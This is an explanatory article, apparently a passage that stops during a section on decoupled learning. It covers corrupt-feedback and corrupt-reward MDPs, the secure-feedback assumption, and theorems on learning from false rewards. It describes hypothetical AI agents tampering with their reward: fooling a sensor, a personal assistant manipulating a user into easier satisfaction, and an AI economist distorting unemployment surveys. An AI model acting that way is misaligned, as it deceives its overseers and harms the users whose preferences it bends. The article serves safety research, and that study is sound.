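# Corrupt-feedback Markov decision processes and the secure-reward assumption in reinforcement learning

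## Markov decision processes and the place of reward in them

A corrupt feedback Markov decision process (CFMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent learning from feedback that the state of the world can distort before the agent receives it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced the model. The CFMDP keeps every part of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, and adds to it.

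Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program or a chess engine, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after each action and shifts towards the actions that bring in more, without anyone showing it the right one. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as its most important distinguishing features. Much of the mathematics comes from the delay, because an action that brings little reward now may still be the right one if it leads to more reward later.

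### The parts of the model

Everything outside the agent is its environment. Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent finds itself in a state Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. One step later a reward Rₜ₊₁ arrives, and the agent is in a new state Sₜ₊₁. Kumar and colleagues write the model as a list of six items, (S, A, p, f, r, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in.
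- A is the set of actions.
- p is the initial state distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state.
- f is the transition function. It gives the probability f(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- r is the reward function, which assigns a number r(s, a) to every pair of a state and an action.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

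"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot's state is just its battery level, high or low, and the battery wears out a little with each recharge. Two robots at "low" that have been recharged a different number of times then have different odds of running flat, so the battery level alone is not a Markov state. If the designer adds the number of past recharges to the state, the condition holds. For this reason, Sutton and Barto treat the Markov condition as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. The state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future. The agent may perceive much less than the full state. A camera image, for example, usually gives only partial information about the state, which the textbook calls an observation.

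### Policies, returns and action values

The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. A policy may be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given state, or stochastic, choosing randomly among several actions in some states.

To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards. That score is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

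Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Some tasks, such as games of chess, break into episodes that end, and a plain sum of rewards (γ = 1) is enough for them. Others continue without limit, and a plain sum can grow to infinity. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted sum stays finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 10 for γ = 0.9. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. An agent that maximises that reward alone is myopic, and its choices can greatly reduce its later rewards, unless its actions affect only the immediate reward.

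The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The action value q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy from then on. A finite MDP always has at least one optimal policy, meaning one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. The action values under optimal play, written q∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

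q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ f(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ q∗(s′, a′)

Under this equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. For γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. An agent that has this solution can act well without looking ahead by picking the action with the highest q∗ in its current state, because q∗ already includes the long-term consequences.

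### A robot with two states

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. A simplified version, with two actions in each state and numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, can be solved by hand.

The battery is either high or low, and the robot can search for cans or recharge. Searching on a high battery always brings in 5 cans, for a reward of 5, and leaves the battery high half the time and low half the time. When the robot searches on a low battery, there is a 0.8 probability that it collects 5 cans and the battery stays low. With probability 0.2, the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −15 and returns the battery to high. The expected reward of searching on a low battery is therefore 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1. Recharging earns no reward and always leaves the battery high.

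| State | Action | Expected reward r(s, a) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 5 | high (0.5) or low (0.5) |
| high | recharge | 0 | high |
| low | search | 1 | low (0.8) or high (0.2) |
| low | recharge | 0 | high |

Let γ be 0.5, and consider the cautious policy: search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low. Write H and L for the values of the two states under this policy. Then

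H = 5 + 0.5 × (0.5H + 0.5L)

L = 0 + 0.5 × H

Putting the second line into the first gives H = 5 + 0.375H, so H = 8 and L = 4.

We can test whether the cautious policy is optimal by letting the robot deviate once and then return to it. Recharging on a high battery is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, against 8 for searching. Searching on a low battery is worth 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8) = 3.4, against 4 for recharging. Neither deviation improves on the policy, so the four values 8, 4, 3.4 and 4 satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the policy is optimal. A robot that always searches does worse from both starting points, with values of about 7.6 and 2.9.

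Whether the robot should search or recharge on a low battery depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0, it compares only the immediate rewards, which are 1 for searching and 0 for recharging, so it searches. Above γ = 2/7, or about 0.29, it recharges instead, because the higher future rewards expected from a full battery outweigh the one can or so that searching brings in on average.

### Learning from received rewards

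That calculation used the table, which an agent normally doesn't have. Even a complete table may be too big to use. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that the fastest computers would take thousands of years to solve its Bellman equation exactly. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead learn from experience, adjusting an estimate or a policy after receiving rewards. Two families of these algorithms matter most here.

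Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins published in 1989, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of each optimal action value. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The term in brackets is the new estimate of the action's value (the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the new state) minus the previous estimate. The step size α, a small positive number, sets how far the agent moves the previous estimate toward the new one.

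Suppose all the robot's estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1. It searches on a low battery, receives 5 and stays at low, so its estimate for that action rises to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. It searches again, but the battery dies and it receives −15, so the estimate drops to 0.5 + 0.1 × (−15 − 0.5) = −1.05. Individual estimates can fluctuate like this for a long time. But if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, Q-learning converges to q∗ with probability 1. For the robot, it converges to the values found by hand, 8, 4, 3.4 and 4, without being given the transition probabilities.

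Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. The policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ (theta), which may be the weights of a neural network. In the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, the agent plays out an episode and then, for each action it took, applies the update

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

The gradient term ∇ log π points in the direction that most increases the probability of choosing the same action again in that state. A large positive return moves θ far in this direction, and a negative return moves it the other way. The logarithm divides the update by the action's current probability, so that actions the agent already takes often don't gain an advantage just from being updated more often. With discounting, the textbook's version of the algorithm also multiplies the update by γᵗ.

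In a small example, the robot has one adjustable preference for each action on a low battery, and an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its preference. Searching and recharging start with equal preferences, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the robot searches and the return is 5, then with α = 0.1 the preference for searching rises by 0.25 and the preference for recharging falls by 0.25, which raises the probability of searching to about 0.62. If the return were −15 instead, the same rule would lower that probability from 0.5 to about 0.18.

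Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, and the agent cannot compute that effect without knowing the environment. The REINFORCE update still follows the gradient of expected performance on average because, by the policy gradient theorem, that gradient can be written without any derivative of the state distribution.

Subtracting from the return any quantity b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action leaves the expected update unchanged. The probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and they still sum to zero when each is multiplied by b(s). On average, then, the policy changes according to how an action's return compares with the returns of the other actions available in the same state. To make the updates less noisy, practitioners typically subtract an estimate of the state's value.

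Both rules get shorter when γ = 0. Q-learning becomes

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + αR

which is a running average of the rewards that followed action a in state s. In the policy-gradient rule, the return shrinks to the single reward that came next. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, build their algorithms on these one-step forms.

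### The reward function and the reward signal

In the robot example, "reward" can mean either the reward function or the reward signal. The reward function is a mathematical object, part of the task's definition, and would be the same if nobody ever built the robot. Its entry for searching on a low battery is r(low, search) = 1. The reward signal is the number the learning program receives after a step, which for a search on a low battery is 5 or −15, never 1. Something has to produce and deliver this signal, perhaps a counter in the robot's bin or a person who types in a score.

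The learning rules use only the reward signal, not the function r. The Q-learning update contains R, the number received, and the policy-gradient update contains it through the return G.

Textbook definitions nevertheless tie the two together from the start. Sutton and Barto don't begin with a reward function at all. They begin with the joint probability of the next state and the next reward, given the current state and action, and they then define the function as the average of the signal:

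r(s, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

On this definition, the 1 in the table is the long-run average of the 5s and the −15s. Their reward hypothesis likewise reduces everything we mean by goals and purposes to maximising the expected sum of a "received scalar signal". Designing a reward signal, in their usage, means designing the part of the environment that computes each number and sends it to the agent.

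That part may well be inside the same machine as the agent. A robot's reward is presumably computed in its own body, just as an animal's is. But *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's chapter on the model, counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, regardless of its physical location. Motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment. So does the computation of reward, because "it defines the task facing the agent", even if the agent knows exactly how that computation works.

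Kumar and colleagues work in the opposite order, starting with r as a description of the intended task. A standard agent then receives r(Sₜ, Aₜ) as its reward at each step. Either way, the standard formalism treats the reward function and the reward signal as the same thing, which is harmless as long as the agent's actions cannot alter the reward before it reaches the learner.

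## The secure-feedback assumption and the case against it

The secure feedback assumption, named by Kumar and colleagues, is that nothing the agent does can change its feedback between the source and the learner. In standard formulations of reinforcement learning, which make this assumption, the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, so an agent that maximises the rewards it receives is also doing the specified task.

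Some errors in the signal are harmless. Suppose the counter in the can-collecting robot's bin reads one can too many as often as it reads one too few, whatever the robot is doing. Many observed rewards are then wrong, but the errors average out in the robot's estimates and favour no action over another. If the counter instead reads too high whenever the robot shakes the bin, the robot overestimates the reward for shaking and learns to do it. The case against the assumption concerns errors like this one, which depend on what the agent does.

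### Why the assumption became standard

The assumption that feedback is secure is partly a matter of definition. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the reward computation in the environment because it defines the agent's task and "thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". An agent that could set its own reward to any number would have no task left.

That is a good argument about the reward function, but it doesn't make the reward signal secure. "Arbitrarily" is a weak condition. The robot cannot arbitrarily change where the cans in the office are, but it can still move them. The chapter places the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's absolute control, and the agent's actions still influence the environment beyond it. The agent might therefore affect a reward computation placed in the environment, unless something else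 prevents this.

In most experiments, the simulator prevents the agent from interfering with its reward. The simulator is a program that takes in an action, updates its internal state and returns an observation and a reward. The reward goes directly from the simulator's code to the learning program through a channel that doesn't exist inside the simulated world. A simulated robot could knock over every object in its office without affecting that channel. Toolkits such as OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, copy the structure of the MDP in this respect. Researchers who used them had little reason to question the secure-feedback assumption, because it was true of their experiments.

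Theories of ideal agents often treat the agent as separate from its environment and connected to it only by inputs and outputs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic and gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of a reinforcement learner that does well in any computable environment, likewise interacts with its environment only by sending out actions and receiving observations and rewards. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because AIXI treats its own policy as fixed and safe from anything that happens in the environment.

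Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy

- has no well-defined input and output channels,
- is smaller than its environment,
- can reason about itself and improve itself, and
- consists of the same kind of parts as the environment.

Feedback is secure only if the agent's inputs are secure, since the reward channel is one of those inputs. Kumar and colleagues address only this part of the problem. In their model, events in the world can corrupt the feedback but cannot change the agent's program.

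### The argument in three premises

Kumar and colleagues don't number the steps of their argument against the assumption, but it comes down to this:

1. Some physical or human process produces the feedback.
2. The agent acts in the same causally connected world as that process.
3. Some of the agent's actions can therefore alter the process or its output.

If all three are true, the feedback that reaches the learner depends partly on the agent's behaviour, and the assumption is false.

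The first premise is hard to dispute. Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe the reward signal as coming from an external evaluator, either a human or a computer, and even a simulator's reward is computed on a physical chip. The second is nearly as hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the "therefore" in the third, which can fail because sharing a world with something does not guarantee a way of altering it. A chess program shares a world with the processor that scores its games, but its only actions are legal moves, and no legal move changes how the processor scores a checkmate. In their glossary, Kumar and colleagues obscure this distinction by defining "embedded" as both "part of the same causally connected world" and "influenceable", though they add that an embedded process may be more or less secure. So the third premise needs evidence in each case.

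There is some evidence that human feedback can be influenced. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of changing the preferences that people state when their answers serve as training data: showing them quantities that are normally hidden from them, training them to follow a particular model of preference, and changing the question. All three had significant effects, although none was meant to change what people actually valued. The researchers influenced the answers deliberately, to get better data, but an assistant that words its own survey questions could use the same means.

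Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), which found that recommendation algorithms can significantly shift how much users report enjoying films and jokes. How far software changes what people want is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that most large experiments on political polarisation found that recommendation algorithms had fairly mild effects, in both directions.

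### Isolation and data collected beforehand

One reply is that designers can isolate the feedback, and Kumar and colleagues agree that this often works. They compare it to computer security, where a strong separation between components leaves fewer ways to interfere. In robotics, the area where the robot moves is often physically separate from the machines that calculate its reward and run its learning algorithm. Kumar and colleagues accept that careful design may satisfy the secure-feedback assumption in some cases.

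Kumar and colleagues argue that many important tasks don't allow an agent to be isolated from the source of its feedback. Isolation, sometimes called "boxing", can include physical barriers and tripwires that detect interference. It remains a good defence for a robot arm, which can sort parts without coming near the computer that scores it. But it can't be a general defence, because an agent such as a personal assistant has to reach its user to do its job, and the user is also the source of its feedback. They expect isolation to be harder in the real world than in their simulations, because real agents have to interact with human supervisors.

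Another reply is to let the agent learn only from data collected before it took any action, an approach known as offline reinforcement learning. An agent that has not yet acted cannot have tampered with anything. Kumar and colleagues also grant that opportunities for tampering may be absent or severely limited in this setting, but they expect realistic deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. Say a company trains an assistant on last year's user ratings, releases it, and retrains it a year later on new ratings. The new ratings come from people who have spent a year using the assistant, so it could have influenced them.

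Offline data can also be distorted from the start, if an earlier system influenced the people who supplied the ratings. The new agent then learns from corrupted feedback even though it has not tampered with it.

### What makes tampering likely

An agent that can tamper with its feedback may still not do so. Uesato and colleagues treat tampering as depending on both capability and incentive. Kumar and colleagues name several factors that raise the risk.

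An agent may first tamper with its feedback by accident while exploring, and the chance of this depends partly on how much each action does. If each action is a small motor movement, only a long and specific sequence may reach the feedback mechanism, and random exploration will rarely produce one. But if an action is an instruction that a lower-level controller carries out in hundreds of steps, one unusual choice may be enough to reach it.

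If the policies that do the task well have little in common with the policies that tamper with the feedback, training on the task may never lead to tampering, even though tampering is possible. Tampering may be hard to avoid when the task requires the agent to handle the things that make up the feedback mechanism. For example, a supervisor who scores a robot for moving boxes is less exposed to tampering than one who scores a conversation she is taking part in.

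Kumar and colleagues saw some evidence of this in their simulations. When the objects that stored the feedback were too far from the objects that provided reward, the agents didn't explore enough to learn that tampering was possible.

Tampering is also more likely when the feedback system is complicated and nobody can easily check whether it still works. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and finds subtle ways to change how net profit is calculated. The firm thinks its assets are worth $1 million, but they would sell for $10. Selling everything regularly would expose the error but cost too much, so the firm finds out late.

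An agent gains far more observed reward by permanently replacing a user's rating form with one that always returns the top score than by steering the user's attention to raise the average slightly. Designers may find such a large, lasting change easier to block in advance, but if they fail to block it, any agent that searches for high observed feedback has a stronger incentive to make it.

A more capable agent finds ways to tamper more easily and recognises sooner when tampering would increase its reward. Capability also changes the other factors, because a barrier that stops one agent may not stop a stronger one with the same task and feedback. Designers therefore cannot tell from the task alone whether the feedback is secure.

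These factors are plausible, but Kumar and colleagues don't measure how much any of them contributes. The factors are more useful for judging which deployments to worry about than for estimating how often tampering will happen.

### Secure feedback and accurate feedback

The feedback a designer supplies can be wrong even before it is corrupted. Standard reinforcement learning also makes the accurate feedback assumption, that this original feedback correctly represents the intended task. Kumar and colleagues keep this assumption so that they can study the effects of insecure feedback alone.

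The problem with inaccurate feedback is reward gaming, in which the agent scores well on uncorrupted but badly specified feedback without doing the intended task. Insecure feedback allows tampering, which is behaviour that makes the observed feedback differ from the true feedback. The can-collecting robot could do either. Suppose its designer wants a tidy office and rewards each can that drops into the bin. If the robot tips out the bin and collects the same cans again, the counter still counts correctly, so the robot is gaming the reward. If it waves its gripper in front of the counter's sensor to register cans that don't exist, it is tampering.

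The two problems need different fixes. The designer can stop the tipping by rewarding cans only when they reach the recycling depot. But rewriting the reward doesn't stop the waving if the new reward still passes through a sensor the robot can fool.

Gaming has had more attention in the field. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes the usual cycle, in which a designer starts with a simple proxy, sees the agent exploit it and adds more requirements. A suitable reward may not always exist, however. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising some reward, among the implicit assumptions that the field should reconsider.

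The vocabulary varies between papers. Everitt and colleagues, whose 2017 model preceded the CFMDP, use "corruption" for both inaccurate and insecure rewards.

### Three hard cases

OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. This is gaming, because the agent received exactly the score that the game computed, but the score was a poor measure of racing. If the agent had found a bug that let certain moves overwrite the score in memory, it would have been tampering, even if the screen showed the same number of points.

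Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI economist that manages an economy and receives a reward computed from indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. The agent finds ways to influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not.

They class this as tampering, but that depends on what one takes the true feedback to be. If it is a score based on actual unemployment, the altered survey corrupts it. But if the score is based on whatever figure the survey reports, the learner receives it unaltered, and the problem is a badly chosen measure, which makes this gaming. The CFMDP alone doesn't determine which description is right. In that model, corruption changes the output of the feedback function but not its inputs, and a survey is naturally an input. To describe the case as tampering, the modeller has to define the feedback function to take actual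 unemployment as its input and count every distortion after that as corruption.

I think the possible fixes support their classification. Protecting the survey would help, whereas a new formula for weighing unemployment against inflation would leave the altered survey in place. They also note that the economist would have a gaming problem anyway, because even a long list of indicators is likely to leave out something important.

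A personal assistant that learns from its user's reported satisfaction could, over time, make the user easier to satisfy. For example, it could encourage a dependence on addictive games, which would make the user's preferences more predictable and the ratings higher. Uesato and colleagues add that it might shift the user towards giving high ratings in general, or towards preferences that simple rules can describe.

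Kumar and colleagues treat this as tampering with the signal, even though the user fills in the form honestly and the form arrives unchanged. They argue that altering the function that produces feedback is no different from altering its output at every step, if the observed feedback is the same in both cases. They define the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation", so ratings given after the manipulation count as corrupt.

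The difficulty is deciding what counts as "manipulation". A good assistant might introduce its user to chamber music, and the user might come to love it and give higher ratings. To decide whether those ratings are corrupt, one must already know which changes of taste count as manipulation, which the definition of tampering was supposed to help determine. Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering can be tricky to define precisely, and that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to maintain its feedback mechanism. In simulations, they get around this by measuring how far observed feedback departs from true feedback and comparing the result with a baseline agent. With a real user, nobody can observe the true feedback, so the designer has to stipulate it.

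### Reward as evaluation and reward as teaching signal

Besides objecting to the secure feedback assumption, Kumar and colleagues argue that the standard framework conflates two uses of reward: evaluation, which measures how well a policy does the intended task, and feedback, which the learning algorithm uses to improve the policy. They assign these uses to separate roles. An environment designer specifies the task and how to evaluate it, and an agent designer chooses the learning algorithm and the feedback. One person may play both roles.

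| | True reward | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines it | environment designer | agent designer |
| What it is for | evaluating the agent | teaching the agent |
| Does the learner receive it? | no | yes, possibly corrupted |
| Can the agent influence it? | no | yes |
| Is it practical to compute? | perhaps only in simulation | yes |

Even if the agent's designer chooses the true reward function as the feedback, the learner receives the output of a physical implementation of that function, and the agent may be able to influence that implementation.

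The designer's reward function expresses preferences over the agent's behaviour, while the reward function inside the agent is a parameter that the designer may set to whatever produces the best behaviour. Kumar and colleagues trace this distinction to *On Separating Agent Designer Goals from Agent Goals* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), which calls the conflation of the two the preferences–parameters confound. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) restates the idea.

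Separating the two can make a large difference even when feedback is perfectly secure. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can see a worm only when it is standing on it. The researchers compared a bird rewarded only for eating with one that was also rewarded for actions it had not taken recently. They averaged the results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each:

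| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Rewarded mostly for novelty, a little for eating | 0.0745 |
| Agent that tracks where worms may be | 0.1153 |

The bird rewarded according to the designer's goal did far worse than one that moved at random. With the reward that included a novelty term, it ate a worm about every 13 steps, because the novelty term made it search the corridors systematically. Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve and not how, which would have ruled out this reward. Their advice makes sense as protection against gaming, but it rests on the assumption that the same reward must be used both to evaluate the agent and to teach it.

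This line of work separates the agent's reward from the designer's because agents are limited. In another experiment, once the bird could see the worm and plan eight or more steps ahead, the designer's own reward worked as well as any other, and Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent never needs a different one. Insecure feedback is a reason for the separation that still applies as agents improve. A stronger agent is better at finding whatever maximises the observed reward, including tampering, so the designer has more reason to question whether the true reward function is the right one to teach with.

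Separating the environment designer from the agent designer also answers a common objection to the idea of tampering. The objection is that an agent that corrupts its feedback has done nothing wrong, because it maximised the reward function it was given. In a post announcing their work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues say that this objection typically assumes the wrong framing. The agent maximised the reward it received, but the environment designer evaluates it by the true reward, and by that measure it may have failed badly. The learning algorithm did what it was built to do, but the agent designer chose that algorithm and that feedback, and could have chosen others.

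## Corrupt reward MDPs and the limits on learning from them

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can alter their own inputs using an imagined device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. Each action consists of a move in the world and a short program that the box runs on whatever the world sends back. The agent receives only the program's output.

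A reward maximiser will program the box to return 1, the highest possible reward, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the reward it expects per step if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at lower values of P. For r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

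Ring and Orseau argue that changing the agent's goal usually doesn't help. For example, an agent whose goal is to predict its inputs would feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the four agents they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason not to use the box constantly, because faked inputs give it no information about that environment.

The delusion box leaves open whether some other agent could learn the intended task from rewards that are partly false.

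### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned that question into a mathematical problem. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP) is an MDP with a finite number of states and two additions to the usual treatment of reward:

- The true reward function Ṙ assigns each state a reward between 0 and 1. The agent never sees it.
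- The corruption function C takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there.

The observed reward in state s is therefore R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)). Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works.

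The same two functions cover an agent that hijacks its reward channel, which the field calls wireheading. The hijacked situations are simply states in which observed and true reward differ. But C itself never changes, and the agent always knows which state it is in. An agent with a delusion box could break both conditions, and Everitt and colleagues list a corruption function that the agent can influence among their open questions. (The CFMDP of 2020 extends the model to other kinds of feedback and lets corruption depend on the agent's query as well as the state.)

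The agent doesn't know the true rewards or the corruption function, only a class of CRMDPs that contains the one it is in. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, which is the expected true reward that the best policy would collect over t steps with full knowledge of the environment, minus the expected true reward that the agent collects. The worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across all members of the class.

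### The No Free Lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch theorem for CRMDPs covers the case where the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. It states that, however an agent learns, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a reversed one that looks the same to the agent. Take any CRMDP and call it μ. In its reversed twin μ⁻, the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The second reversal cancels the first, so the observed reward is unchanged:

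C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s)

The agent chooses its actions from the states and rewards it has observed, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. At each step it earns Ṙ(s) in μ and 1 − Ṙ(s) in μ⁻. If G and G⁻ are its expected totals over t steps in μ and μ⁻, then G + G⁻ = t.

Now let M and m be the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can reach in μ. The highest total in μ⁻ is then t − m, since the policy that does worst in μ does best in its twin. The agent's two regrets add up to

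(M − G) + (t − m − G⁻) = M − m

so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. But M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy in μ. Choosing the μ for which this quantity is largest gives the theorem.

The smallest example has two states. The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and it can move between them freely. If both readings are correct, the best policy stays in the shower and earns t over t steps. A robot that spends a fraction x of its time there earns tx, so its regret is t(1 − x). If both readings are reversed, the kitchen is truly worth 1 and the shower 0, so the robot earns t(1 − x) and its regret is tx. The two regrets sum to t, so the larger is at least t/2. The robot can guarantee a regret of exactly t/2 by splitting its time evenly, and experience won't help it improve on this guarantee.

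Everitt and colleagues don't find this result surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. It is also a worst-case result, so a world with reversed readings counts as much as a normal one. An agent that starts out trusting its readings will do well if they are correct, but the theorem shows that it cannot learn from the rewards themselves whether that trust was justified.

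### Limiting the corruption

Any positive result therefore has to restrict which corruptions are possible. Everitt and colleagues assume limited reward corruption, meaning that a possibly empty set of states is known to be safe and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. For example, a state might be known to be safe because the agent is back in the laboratory, where its designers have checked everything.

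They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is never far from the true one, but all their examples violate this because a corrupt state can have a very high observed reward but a true reward of zero.

Later work on corrupted rewards often limits the corruption in other ways. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that only a fraction ε of the reward samples is corrupt. Like the No Free Lunch proof, its lower bound compares two MDPs with identical observed rewards, but their optimal values differ only by an amount proportional to √ε. An agent in this setting still gets mostly uncorrupted samples from every state, whereas a corrupt state in a CRMDP gives the same false reward on every visit, so revisiting it to check doesn't help.

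*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) measures corruption by its total size over all episodes. A single state that always gives a false reward adds to that total in every episode, so the total would soon exceed a fixed budget. The CRMDP therefore models a broken sensor better than the other two, which suit occasional bad data.

To make their next result stronger, Everitt and colleagues also assume an easy environment. The agent can reach any state from any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are also common, meaning that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of the risky states therefore have a true reward of at least 1/2. Everitt and colleagues admit that outside toy problems, an agent usually can't stay in any state it chooses.

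### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues compare two idealised Bayesian agents. Each starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every CRMDP in the class, and updates it on what it observes. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward, while the CR agent maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. If the CR agent concludes that a state with high observed reward is probably corrupt, it avoids that state.

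Both agents can fail almost completely. For any number n of risky states, if at least two of them may be corrupt, there is a class of CRMDPs that satisfies all the assumptions but gives both agents a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step. The maximum reward per step is 1, so with 100 risky states they can lose 99% of it.

An example with four states, at most two of them corrupt, shows how this happens to the CR agent. Suppose its prior treats perfect scores as more likely to be corrupt, so after visiting every state it settles on C, where the observed reward is 0.75.

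| State | Observed reward | True reward if nothing is corrupt | True reward in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bad case, only A and C are corrupt, and high true rewards are still common enough for the environment to count as easy. The agent stays in C and earns 0.25 per step when it could have earned 1. It has already seen every reading, so it will never learn anything that makes it switch states. If its prior had led it to prefer B or D, the same construction would have made that state the bad one. The RL agent always prefers D, the state with the highest reading, so its bad case is the one where D's true reward is 0.25.

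The theorem assumes that the CR agent's prior produces a single favourite state in at least one member of the class, as nearly all priors do. It doesn't show that the agent fails in every class, or even in most members of this one. The CR agent's policy is the best available according to its own prior, but its designers have no guarantee that the prior is right about which states are corrupt, and the rewards can't correct the prior's errors.

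This matters even for an agent that treats reward as evidence. Such an agent may have no motive to corrupt its reward, as is commonly hoped, but it can still settle in a corrupt state by mistake.

### Decoupled reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If a shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, every reading the robot gets about the shower comes from a broken sensor.

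Their remedy is decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. At each step in state s, the agent receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and a reading of its reward, or a blank if that reward isn't observable from s. They assume that corruption depends on the agent's current state, that at most q of the risky states are corrupt, and that every reading taken in any other state is correct or blank.

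In the shower and kitchen example, suppose that at most one of the two states is corrupt. An ordinary agent that reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen can rule out only the possibility that both readings are wrong, so the true rewards could be 1 and 0, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. A decoupled agent reads both states' rewards from each state. If it reads 1 for the shower and 0 for the kitchen each time, the readings must be true, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

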